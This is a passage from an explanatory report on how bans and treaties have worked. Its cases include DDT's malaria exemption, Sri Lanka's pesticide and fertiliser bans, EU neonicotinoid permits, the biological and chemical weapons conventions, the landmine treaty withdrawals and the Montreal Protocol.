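In the late 1990s, governments began negotiating a treaty on persistent organic pollutants, chemicals that last for years, travel long distances and accumulate in fat. Some environmental groups wanted a deadline for ending the use of DDT. Hundreds of malaria specialists objected that poor countries would lose a cheap protection against the disease before they had a replacement, and the negotiators added an exemption for this use.

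The result, the Stockholm Convention, came into force in 2004 and now binds 185 countries and the European Union. It lists some chemicals for elimination and others, including DDT, for restriction. Members may make or use DDT only against disease-carrying insects, following WHO guidance, and only where they lack a safe, effective and affordable alternative. Those that do must sign a public register and report every three years. A group of experts reviews the reports, and the members then decide whether anyone still needs DDT.

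Under this exemption, health programmes cut their use of DDT by 94 per cent, from up to 6,170 tonnes in 2008 to 369 tonnes in 2023, according to *DDT* (2025) by van den Berg, Amwele and colleagues. By 2023 only India, South Africa and Zimbabwe still used it. India, long the largest user by far, said it would stop from April 2025.

The treaty seems to have caused only some of this decline. Mosquito resistance to DDT was a major reason countries switched. Ethiopia, for example, used 1,445 tonnes in 2008 and changed to another insecticide the next year, after its main malaria mosquito had become resistant. International money also helped by paying for a state-owned Indian company, now the world's only DDT manufacturer, to move into products such as treated bed nets.

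Cost keeps the last users of DDT from switching to other insecticides. The newest ones for spraying houses cost two to four times as much as DDT, but most of a programme's budget goes on other things, so switching would raise the total cost per person by 16 to 24 per cent. South Africa pays for its spraying without foreign aid and says it will stop using DDT when it can afford to. Zimbabwe intends to keep DDT as a last resort. Both depend on the Indian company, which still makes DDT for export.

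As of August 2026, the DDT register in the Stockholm Convention's *Acceptable Purposes* listed 13 countries. Most of them no longer used DDT, though some wanted it for emergencies. Eight other countries had withdrawn from the register. In 2025 the convention's members concluded that countries relying on DDT might still need it "only in very specific settings", according to the convention's *Eleventh Expert Group Meeting on DDT*. They will review the question again in 2027.

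Exemptions do not always stay so narrow. The members agreed to eliminate chlorpyrifos, another insecticide, but the number of exempted uses grew from 7 to 22 during the talks, according to Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention*.

### Did the DDT ban cause malaria deaths?

The ban on DDT did not stop malaria programmes from using it. The American order exempted public health and did not apply to exports, and the later treaty explicitly exempts malaria control. A character in Michael Crichton's novel *State of Fear* (2004) says that the ban killed more people than Hitler, and commentators have made much the same claim in earnest, on the mistaken assumption that malaria programmes could no longer use DDT.

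The dates also do not support blaming the American order against DDT for malaria's resurgence. WHO gave up its eradication campaign in 1969, three years before the order, after problems with resistance, funding and weak health services. The campaign had never covered most of tropical Africa, where most malaria deaths occur. In Sri Lanka, spraying had cut the disease to 17 recorded cases in 1963. Officials stopped spraying because they thought they had beaten the disease, and the country had more than half a million cases in 1969. They went back to DDT, but the mosquitoes grew resistant, and in 1977 the programme switched to another insecticide.

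DDT's reputation may have kept some health programmes from using it even where the law allowed them to. In 2008 a Ugandan court stopped spraying in two districts, and the government did not resume spraying after the order was lifted. Botswana told the treaty's secretariat that it had switched from DDT in 1998 because it could not get good-quality supplies and because householders disliked the stains on their walls. Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the deaths such decisions caused.

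South Africa offers the best test because it stopped using DDT in two provinces and then brought it back. Spraying in the 1950s had cleared the country of *Anopheles funestus*, a mosquito that prefers to bite people. In the next fifty years it was found only once before the epidemic of 1999–2000, according to *Pyrethroid resistance in southern African Anopheles funestus extends to Likoma Island*. In 1996 KwaZulu-Natal and Mpumalanga replaced DDT with pyrethroids, a newer class of insecticide. *Malaria control in South Africa 2000–2010* (Moonasar, Nuthulaganti and colleagues, 2012) attributes the switch to public dislike of DDT. Pyrethroids worked equally well at the time.

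Then *Anopheles funestus* came back, and it was resistant to pyrethroids. In tests, DDT still killed every mosquito that researchers had collected. KwaZulu-Natal, the worst-hit province, returned to DDT in March 2000, and malaria cases fell sharply the next year.

| Year | Cases, South Africa | Deaths, South Africa | Cases, KwaZulu-Natal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 63,663 | 453 | 41,786 |
| 2001 | 25,731 | 114 | 9,473 |
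| 2010 | 6,741 | 66 | 380 |

Giving up DDT probably made the epidemic worse, but it was not the only cause. Barnes, Durrheim and colleagues (2005), in *Effect of Artemether-Lumefantrine Policy and Improved Vector Control on Malaria Burden*, date the rise in KwaZulu-Natal from 1995, the year before the switch away from DDT. The malaria parasite was also becoming resistant to the standard drug, which by 2000 cured only 11 per cent of patients. People who stay infected pass the parasite on to more mosquitoes, so drug resistance also increases transmission.

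The recovery had several causes too. Teams began spraying houses across the border in southern Mozambique in October 2000, and in January 2001 KwaZulu-Natal introduced a new drug, which cured 97 of 98 patients in a trial. These changes came too close together to separate their effects. But by 2003 researchers could find the mosquito *Anopheles funestus* at only three sites in the north of the province. The new drug would not have removed the mosquito, so spraying must have contributed to the recovery.

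South Africa's experience therefore supports the exemption. It shows that DDT can save lives when mosquitoes resist the alternatives, and that a country needs more than one insecticide in reserve. No law had stopped the two provinces from using DDT, so their experience is not evidence that a ban killed people, and officials could bring DDT back quickly.

### Sri Lanka's bans on the most poisonous pesticides

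Regulators worried about DDT's effects over decades, but in Sri Lanka pesticides were causing a more immediate harm. By the early 1990s the country had one of the highest suicide rates in the world, and pesticides, which most farming families kept at home, accounted for a large share of the deaths. Many people who poison themselves act during a short crisis, and most survivors do not later die by suicide. Whether someone survives depends a good deal on how toxic the nearest product is.

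The country's pesticide regulator removed the worst products a few at a time and left other pesticides available to farmers. In 1984 it banned parathion and methyl parathion, the chemical that had replaced DDT on American cotton. By 1995 it had stopped imports, for ordinary farm use, of the remaining insecticides in the WHO's most hazardous class. It banned endosulfan in 1998 and phased out three more products between 2008 and 2011.

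*The impact of pesticide regulations on suicide in Sri Lanka* (Gunnell, Fernando et al., 2007) compared the dates of the bans with national suicide figures. The suicide rate rose eightfold from 1950 to a peak of 47 per 100,000 people in 1995, then halved by 2005. The country had 19,769 fewer suicides in 1996–2005 than in 1986–1995. Changes in unemployment, divorce, alcohol misuse and the civil war did not match the fall.

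The later bans had a similar effect. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) found that the rate of suicide by pesticide fell from 8.5 per 100,000 in 2011 to 4.2 in 2015. The rate of suicide by other means rose only from 9.9 to 10.1, so few people seem to have switched methods.

These studies have no comparison country, and hospitals were getting better at treating poisoning, which would also have reduced deaths. The change in hospital records after each ban is harder to explain by better treatment. *Influence of pesticide regulation on acute poisoning deaths in Sri Lanka* (Roberts, Karunarathna and colleagues, 2003) followed cases in the district of Anuradhapura. Deaths from the products restricted by 1995 fell, but farmers switched to endosulfan, and deaths from it rose from one in 1994 to 50 in 1998. After the regulator banned endosulfan, those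 deaths fell to three within three years. Total pesticide deaths in the district were still about as high as in 1991, because deaths from other products had risen. The regulator had to keep checking which products were killing people and act again.

The policy prevented deaths in the country as a whole, which was its purpose. But hospital admissions for pesticide poisoning rose during the 1990s, so the policy appears to fail the first of the three tests for a ban, which is whether the activity stopped.

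The bans do not appear to have reduced harvests. In *Do targeted bans of insecticides to prevent deaths from self-poisoning result in reduced agricultural output?* (2008), Manuweera, Eddleston and colleagues found no drop in rice and vegetable yields after the main bans beyond the usual fluctuations, which neighbouring countries also had. One would expect this result when growers have a less dangerous substitute.

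### The 2021 ban on all farm chemicals

In April 2021 President Gotabaya Rajapaksa announced that Sri Lanka would farm organically, and in early May his government stopped imports of synthetic fertilisers and pesticides, although he had promised voters a ten-year transition. He said the policy would protect health, but the country was also running out of foreign currency, and fertiliser was a large import.

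The ban on imports was easy to enforce, because Sri Lanka is an island and made almost no synthetic fertiliser. The regulator had also relied on import controls for its earlier bans. But this time farmers had no adequate substitute. Rice needs a lot of nitrogen, and the country could not produce or buy enough compost and manure to supply it. In a survey that July by Verité Research, a think tank in Colombo, nearly two thirds of farmers supported the idea of organic farming, but most of those wanted more than a year to switch.

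The government began making exceptions within months and lifted most of the ban in late November, after farmers had already planted the main rice crop. In 2022 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Food Programme estimated that the year's rice harvest would be about 3 million tonnes, about 42 per cent less than in 2021. Nordhaus and Shah (2022), in *In Sri Lanka, Organic Farming Went Catastrophically Wrong*, reported that the price of rice had risen by about half and that the government had spent $450 million on imported rice. They estimated the tea industry's losses at $425 million. If these figures are right, the policy cost more foreign currency than it could have saved.

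The ban was only partly responsible for this. World fertiliser prices had risen steeply, and in 2022 the currency collapsed, so many farmers could not get fertiliser or fuel even after the government allowed imports again. The collapse also caused much of the later rise in food prices, which by September 2022 were over 90 per cent higher than a year earlier. But the main rice crop was short of fertiliser before the worst of the crisis, mainly because of the ban.

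### Neonicotinoids and the emergency permits

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that growers usually apply as a coating on seeds. The growing plant absorbs the chemical, which protects it from sap-sucking insects but also gets into the pollen and nectar that bees collect. In 2013 the European Union restricted the use of three of them, clothianidin, imidacloprid and thiamethoxam, on crops that attract bees. In 2018 it banned all use of the three outside permanent greenhouses.

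European pesticide law lets a government permit an unapproved product for up to 120 days if a pest threatens crops and nothing else will control it. Sugar beet growers soon asked for such permits because aphids spread a virus that can ruin the crop. After French growers lost more than a quarter of their usual harvest in 2020, parliament allowed treated beet seed again. The European Food Safety Authority reviewed 17 permits that 11 countries had granted for beet in 2020 and 2021 and judged them all justified.

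A wider count by the campaign group PAN Europe found 236 emergency permits for banned pesticides between 2019 and 2022, almost half of them for neonicotinoids. Permits that governments renew every spring are not really emergency measures. They prolong the use of banned pesticides, as exemptions did for the fumigant methyl bromide. In January 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments could not use emergency permits for seeds treated with products that the EU had expressly banned. France then dropped its plan to allow such seeds for that year's beet crop.

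The dispute in France then moved to acetamiprid, a neonicotinoid that the EU still approves. A 2016 French law had banned the whole family, so French growers could not use a product that competitors elsewhere in the EU could use. In July 2025 parliament passed the Duplomb law, which included a provision that would have let acetamiprid return. About 2.2 million people signed a petition against the return of neonicotinoids. In August the Constitutional Council struck down the provision because it set too few limits on exemptions from the ban.

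Supporters tried again with tighter conditions. On the night of 20 July 2026, the National Assembly adopted an emergency farming law by 296 votes to 224 (Delacroix, 2026, *Loi d'urgence agricole*). It allows exemptions for acetamiprid on hazelnuts, and for a related insecticide, flupyradifurone, on apples, cherries and sugar beet, after a decision by the national health and safety agency.

The Constitutional Council upheld these provisions on 14 August. According to LCP's *Acétamipride*, a report by the French parliamentary television channel, the Council accepted that both chemicals harm pollinators and birds and pose risks to human health. But it held that parliament could allow them in order to protect threatened crops and spare growers unequal competition within Europe. It added two conditions, one on the area an exemption may cover and one on the time the agency has to decide.

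The law took effect that month, and the left-wing party La France insoumise introduced a bill to restore the full ban. LCP's *La proposition de loi LFI visant à interdire l'acétamipride rejetée en commission* reports that the Assembly's economic affairs committee rejected the bill on 21 October 2026, eight days before the full chamber was due to take it up.

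## Biological weapons, chemical weapons and landmines, 1925 to 2026

French growers wanted acetamiprid back partly because competitors elsewhere in Europe could still use it. Governments similarly worry that if they give up a weapon their enemy keeps, they might lose a war. The treaties on biological weapons, chemical weapons and landmines dealt with this fear in different ways, and states have broken or left those treaties in different ways.

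### The Geneva Protocol

Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. In June 1925 governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war but let countries keep making and storing them. Many countries, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, joined only on condition that they could use gas against an enemy who used it first.

The Geneva Protocol's ban on using chemical weapons held best between enemies who could both retaliate with them. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all had large stocks of gas and did not use it against each other in battle, although Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked. Fear of retaliation probably explains most of this restraint. Italy had joined the protocol but used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Japan, which had not ratified it, used gas in China. Neither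 Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. In the 1980s Iraq, also a party to the protocol, used gas against Iran and then against its own Kurdish citizens, and the UN Security Council imposed no penalty.

### A treaty without inspectors

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. Germ weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. American officials also saw that cheap germ weapons would help poorer countries more than their own.

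This cleared the way for the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also may not have weapons designed to spread them. Existing members had nine months to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use.

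The ban therefore depends largely on purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, and an inspector might see much the same equipment in both cases. This was one reason the negotiators left out inspections. The other was that the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory. The United States had already given up its own weapons, so it had little to lose from a treaty that nobody could verify. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, could veto any action there.

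The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and then broke it. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes disguised as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people on a secret weapons programme.

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military compound in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. American officials suspected a leak but had no right to inspect the site. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson was able to visit the city in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the compound.

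By then a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, had told Britain about the programme, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had existed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had long believed that the Americans were running a similar programme. He changed his mind after touring American sites in December 1991 and finding no sign of one. Alibek had an obvious interest in explaining himself this way. But if he was telling the truth, the lack of inspections hid Soviet cheating and also let Soviet scientists believe that their rivals were cheating too.

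Russia never opened its military laboratories to foreign visitors. The US State Department has said in recent compliance reports that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. Governments spent the late 1990s drafting inspection rules for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss cheats and might expose American defence research and commercial secrets. Members set up another working group in 2022, but the convention still has no inspectorate.

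### Inspecting chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, has much stronger verification. A new member must declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them within 30 days. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declaration on site, monitor the stocks and confirm their destruction.

Members must also control precursors, the chemicals from which someone could make a weapon. Banning them all would be impractical because many go into everyday products such as plastics, inks and pesticides. The convention therefore sorts chemicals into three lists. Each country may have at most one tonne in total of the chemicals on the strictest list, and only for research, medicine or protection. Companies that make larger amounts of the more common ones have to report them and let inspectors in. Members also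 restrict exports to countries outside the treaty. The main trade association of American chemical companies, whose members earned their money from products the convention did not ban, supported these rules. The makers of leaded petrol and DDT, by contrast, had fought restrictions on their products.

A member can also demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. A government that does so risks a demand in return, and if the inspectors find nothing, a country that is violating the convention can claim to be innocent.

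Destroying the declared chemical weapons took much longer than planned. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. The United States had ten years to finish, then received two five-year extensions and a last deadline of September 2023. Russia finished in 2017. OPCW (2023) confirmed that the United States had destroyed its last declared munition on 7 July 2023, at a plant in Kentucky, and that inspectors had by then verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes worldwide.

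This figure covers only what governments declared. The news site This is Beirut noted at the time that some countries probably still had secret reserves. Egypt, Israel and North Korea were not among the 193 members.

### Syria and the Novichok poisonings

In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The United States blamed the Syrian government and threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's ally, then helped arrange a deal under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by June 2014 an international operation had shipped them out of the country.

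Syria had not declared everything. Government forces later attacked towns with chlorine, a common industrial chemical that the convention forbids only as a weapon. In April 2017 they used sarin again, at Khan Shaykhun. Investigators working for the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government within seven months, whereas the cause of the Sverdlovsk deaths had remained in dispute for thirteen years. Russia then ended the investigators' mandate with a Security Council veto.

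Members of the convention found ways around the veto. In 2018 they voted to let the OPCW name those responsible for attacks in Syria, and in 2021 they took away Syria's right to vote. The United States also bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and, with Britain and France, in 2018. These measures did not remove the hidden weapons. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors search for what was left, and the OPCW said more than 100 sites might need checking.

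Russia's own declaration was in doubt by then. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile, the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter fell seriously ill in Salisbury, England, after being poisoned with Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed. Both survived, but that July the same poison killed Dawn Sturgess, a local woman with no connection to them. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed the poison's identity. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, which Russia denied, and more than 20 countries expelled about 150 Russian diplomats.

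In 2019 members added the Novichok agents to the convention's strictest list, the first time they had changed it. The next year, despite the expulsions and the new rule, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok agent. The European Union put sanctions on senior Russian officials, and in 2023 Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Vladimir Putin had authorised the attack on Skripal.

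The convention has therefore been more effective at eliminating large arsenals than small secret stocks. Russia and the United States no longer have the tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical agents that they could have used in a war. But a few grams are enough for an assassination, and inspectors cannot punish violators. That is left to other governments, which have limited means of punishing a nuclear power with a veto in the UN Security Council.

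### A treaty that did not wait for the great powers

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on or comes near it, and it can stay live for decades after a war ends. In the mid-1990s, UN talks on mines produced only modest limits because every country had to agree. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa fourteen months later to sign a total ban. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how campaigners and a group of small and middle powers then worked outside the UN system, without the countries that would have blocked them. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the ban.

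Members of the Mine Ban Treaty may not use, make, keep or transfer antipersonnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land. The treaty does not cover mines that only a vehicle can set off. It has no permanent inspection body. Members report on themselves each year, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines checks on them in its annual report, *Landmine Monitor*.

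The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the landmine treaty. Its founders preferred a strict treaty without them to a weak one with them. The treaty binds members even when they are fighting a country that never joined. Global Rift, citing the 2026 edition of *Landmine Monitor*, reports that 94 countries have destroyed their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all, and that 32 members have cleared all their known minefields.

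The evidence on harm is less encouraging. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, a tenth more than in 2024 and the most since 2020, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary by the mine-clearance charity MAG. About 84 per cent of the victims were civilians. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) counts 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria, together just over half of the total. Neither country belongs to the treaty. In Syria the number rose by more than half as people went home after Assad's fall, often to places where old mines were still in the ground. The rise is therefore weak evidence of whether members obey the ban, but it shows how much harm a treaty can leave untouched when the main users stay outside it.

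### Five countries leave

Many countries in eastern Europe joined the treaty when war with Russia seemed unlikely. Sydorenko and Ivasiv (2025), in *Security vs. Norms*, add that governments there saw membership as a step towards joining NATO and the European Union. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, in which it laid very large numbers of mines, changed their view of the risk.

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention. The Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025) gives two reasons: military threats to NATO members next to Russia and Belarus had grown, and the four countries' forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in the weapons they used. *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the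 Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (2025), from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, likewise cites the country's defence needs in a worse security environment.

A government that wants to leave the treaty must notify all other members, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and explain its reasons in full. The withdrawal takes effect six months later. If the country is then fighting a war, it remains bound until the war ends. The drafters of an AI treaty would also have to decide how hard to make it to leave.

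| Country | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

*Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that no humanitarian disarmament treaty had ever lost so many members. The remaining members expressed "regret" at their meeting in December 2025. New Zealand, also speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this wording was too weak.

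Ukraine was already at war and could not leave in the same way, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The law professor Duncan Hollis examined its options in the *Ukraine Symposium* (2025) on Articles of War, a blog about the law of war, and found none that worked. The treaty's drafters foresaw that a country under attack might want its mines back, and they wrote the withdrawal rule to prevent this. Articles of War explains that Ukraine also cannot use Russia's mines as an excuse, because Russia never joined and because members' duties do not depend on what their enemies do. The other members agreed that the treaty does not permit suspension. Mine Action Review, which monitors mine clearance, reports that Ukraine had still not given formal notice of withdrawal by August 2026.

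Their decision had little practical effect. According to ABC News, *Landmine Monitor* found that Ukraine had used antipersonnel mines, as had Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. A rule against leaving the treaty in wartime kept Ukraine legally bound when it had the most reason to disobey, and the other members could not make it comply.

The five countries that left have been more cautious. Poland's deputy defence minister told the Associated Press that his country would lay mines only "when there is a realistic threat of Russian aggression" (*Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines and will use them*, 2026). Until then it will store them. Poland had destroyed its old stock by 2016, so it has to start production again. Its prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that Poland would be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours (Reuters, *Poland can mine border within 48 hours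 after Ottawa Convention exit*, 2026). In November 2026 Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reported that Poland and Finland planned to make millions of mines.

The five countries still have to follow an older, weaker agreement that limits how armies may use mines. Articles of War's *What Is Left After Leaving Ottawa?* argues that this agreement could protect civilians nearly as well as the ban if governments apply it in good faith. That is a lot to assume, and even carefully laid mines put civilians at more risk than no mines.

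The United States has loosened its policy too. It sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine under President Biden in 2024, and in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the geographical limits on their use by American forces, as Abramson reports. Yet countries have continued to join the treaty. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025, and Lebanon soon afterwards. In late 2026 the treaty had 162 members.

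### Do states ban only the weapons they do not need?

Sceptics argue that none of these treaties required much sacrifice, because states agree to ban only weapons that they do not need.

A good deal of evidence supports this. Nixon gave up germ weapons when the United States already had nuclear ones. Gas is unreliable against troops with masks and protective suits, and a change of wind can blow it back. The United States championed a landmine ban in the 1990s but did not join, because it said it still needed mines in Korea. Five members left the treaty as soon as they thought they might need mines again. The Loop's *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?*, which opposes the withdrawals, acknowledges that the countries outside the treaty include major powers that make mines or have made them.

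The argument can become circular, however. If a state's decision to give up a weapon is taken as proof that it did not need it, no case could count against the claim. Maas noticed a similar habit of explaining restraint away after the event. A fairer test is whether a country's armed forces wanted the weapon at the time of the ban.

By that standard there are several counterexamples. In 2008 Britain's prime minister, Gordon Brown, supported a treaty against cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. According to Zhu, in *The landmine ban hands Britain's enemies an advantage*, the armed forces strongly opposed this. Zhu thinks that both this treaty and the landmine ban were mistakes, but the opposition suggests that the armed forces still considered cluster munitions useful.

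Finland is an even better counterexample. It stayed out of the landmine treaty for more than a decade because its army relied on mines to defend its land border with Russia, which is about 1,300 kilometres long. It joined anyway in 2012, destroyed more than a million mines and paid for other weapons to replace them. It left when the threat from Russia grew. Finland's case shows that a state can give up a weapon its army wants, but may want it back if the threat it faces grows.

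Chemical weapons are harder to classify. The United States started making new nerve gas shells in 1987, only six years before it signed the convention, so its armed forces evidently still saw a use for them. But the Cold War ended in those six years, and the main enemy agreed to destroy its own stocks under inspection. The need for the weapons fell partly because both sides disarmed together. A treaty can therefore reduce how much its members need a weapon, an effect missing from the sceptical argument.

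The Soviet germ programme suggests a harsher version of the argument, in which states may sign any ban but obey only those that require them to give up little. Norway is some evidence against this, because it also borders Russia and has stayed in the landmine treaty while Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left. But its land border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long, in the far north, so it gives up less by forgoing mines than Finland did. Most other members have no reason to expect an invasion, so the fact that they have stayed so far is weak evidence of what they would do if they expected one.

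## Ozone-depleting chemicals, 1974 to 2026

By the early 1970s people relied on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. Their manufacturers opposed restrictions for more than ten years. But countries did not need CFCs for defense, so a treaty against them did not face the fear of invasion that led Finland and Poland to leave the landmine ban.

The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, now has 198 members. They have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. That figure leaves out the large quantities that factories turn into other chemicals. Leaks from this use are one reason the ozone layer may recover later than scientists had expected.

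### How CFCs destroy ozone

Thomas Midgley, who had discovered the lead additive for petrol, led the team at General Motors that developed CFCs in 1928. At the time, refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. CFCs do not burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing. DuPont sold them under the name Freon.

In 1971 the British chemist James Lovelock began a voyage to Antarctica and found traces of CFC-11, one of the two most common CFCs, wherever he sampled the air. He wrote that the gas posed "no conceivable hazard". Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wondered where the gas would end up and published their answer in *Nature* in June 1974.

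Nothing in the lower atmosphere removes CFCs, they argued, so the gases survive for decades and drift up into the stratosphere. This is where about 90 per cent of the atmosphere's ozone lies, at heights of roughly 10 to 50 kilometres. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two, and it absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. High in the stratosphere, ultraviolet light is strong enough to break a CFC molecule and free a chlorine atom, which then takes part in two reactions:

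- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone and leaves ordinary oxygen behind. In the second, a loose oxygen atom pulls that atom away from the chlorine, which can then react with another ozone molecule. A single chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it gets locked up in a more stable compound, so a gas that made up less than a billionth of the air could matter. Because CFCs last so long, the damage would continue for most of a century after people stopped releasing them.

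In 1974 the claim that these chemicals destroy ozone was a theory, and nobody had measured any loss. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7 per cent of the ozone layer. As chemists remeasured the reactions, the Academy's estimate rose to about 16 per cent in 1979, then fell to between 5 and 9 per cent in 1982 and between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. The predicted loss was therefore falling when governments began to negotiate.

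### Banning spray cans

The United States used about half the world's CFCs in the mid-1970s, and roughly half of that went into spray cans. CFCs were easy to replace there because butane and propane could push out hairspray just as well and cost less, and people could also buy a pump or a stick deodorant. The wax maker S. C. Johnson gave up CFCs in 1975, Oregon passed a state ban that year, and many shoppers stopped buying sprays. By the time federal agencies banned CFCs in most spray cans, from late 1978, sales had fallen steeply. The ban exempted a few essential products, such as asthma inhalers.

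Sweden, Canada and Norway adopted similar bans. The European Community, whose members included several other large producers, asked only for a 30 per cent cut in aerosol use. It also capped production capacity, but companies already had far more capacity than they were using.

These early bans ended one use of CFCs in a few countries. World production dipped for several years but was back to about its 1974 level by the mid-1980s, because demand was growing for refrigeration, foam and solvents to clean electronic circuits.

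DuPont, the largest producer, told Congress in 1974 that it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened health. Robert Kehoe had made nearly the same promise about leaded petrol in 1925. DuPont spent millions of dollars looking for substitutes but gave up around 1980, because the candidates would cost several times as much as CFCs and no law required customers to buy them. When EPA proposed in 1980 to limit all uses of CFCs, producers and their customers formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose it, and the Reagan administration let the proposal drop.

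### A treaty before the proof

In March 1985 about twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation on the ozone layer but did not limit any chemical. Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. NASA's satellite had recorded the low values too, but its software had flagged them as possible errors. When NASA rechecked the data, it found that the thinning covered an area larger than the United States.

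No model had predicted this "hole", and scientists disagreed about its cause. Some suspected chlorine, while others suspected solar activity or winds that brought in air with little ozone. In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed the explanation that turned out to be right. Over most of the world, compounds such as hydrogen chloride keep chlorine from attacking ozone. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air so cold that clouds form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles release the chlorine in a form that sunlight breaks apart when it returns in spring, and the chlorine then destroys a great deal of ozone in a few weeks.

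Because nobody had yet proved this, the diplomats who negotiated in 1987 set the hole aside and relied on the models that predicted slow worldwide ozone loss. The US government wanted a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95 per cent, while the European Community preferred to limit production near its existing level. US officials also disagreed among themselves, and Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, reportedly suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses instead. But White House economists calculated that preventing deaths from skin cancer would be worth far more than the cost of the cuts, and President Reagan backed his negotiators.

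On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It froze the use of five CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989, then required cuts of 20 per cent from 1993 and 50 per cent from 1998. It also froze the use of three halons, bromine compounds used to put out fires.

That same month, research aircraft were flying from southern Chile into the ozone hole. Their instruments showed that ozone dropped sharply wherever chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the two reactions) rose. The scientists announced this about two weeks after the signing. Many substitutes also came after the signing. In January 1988, AT&T and a small Florida company presented a solvent, made partly from orange peel, that could replace CFCs in cleaning circuit boards. A replacement for the CFC in refrigerators did not reach commercial production until about 1990.

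Governments agreed to halve CFCs while the cause of the ozone hole was in doubt and several of the largest uses had no replacement on sale. But they had a well-tested theory of how chlorine destroys ozone, and they gave industry more than ten years to make the cuts.

### DuPont changes its position

DuPont and the Alliance first changed position in September 1986, a year before the treaty, when they supported an international limit on the growth of CFCs. They feared that the United States would otherwise restrict CFCs on its own again and leave the market to European competitors. DuPont also told EPA it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

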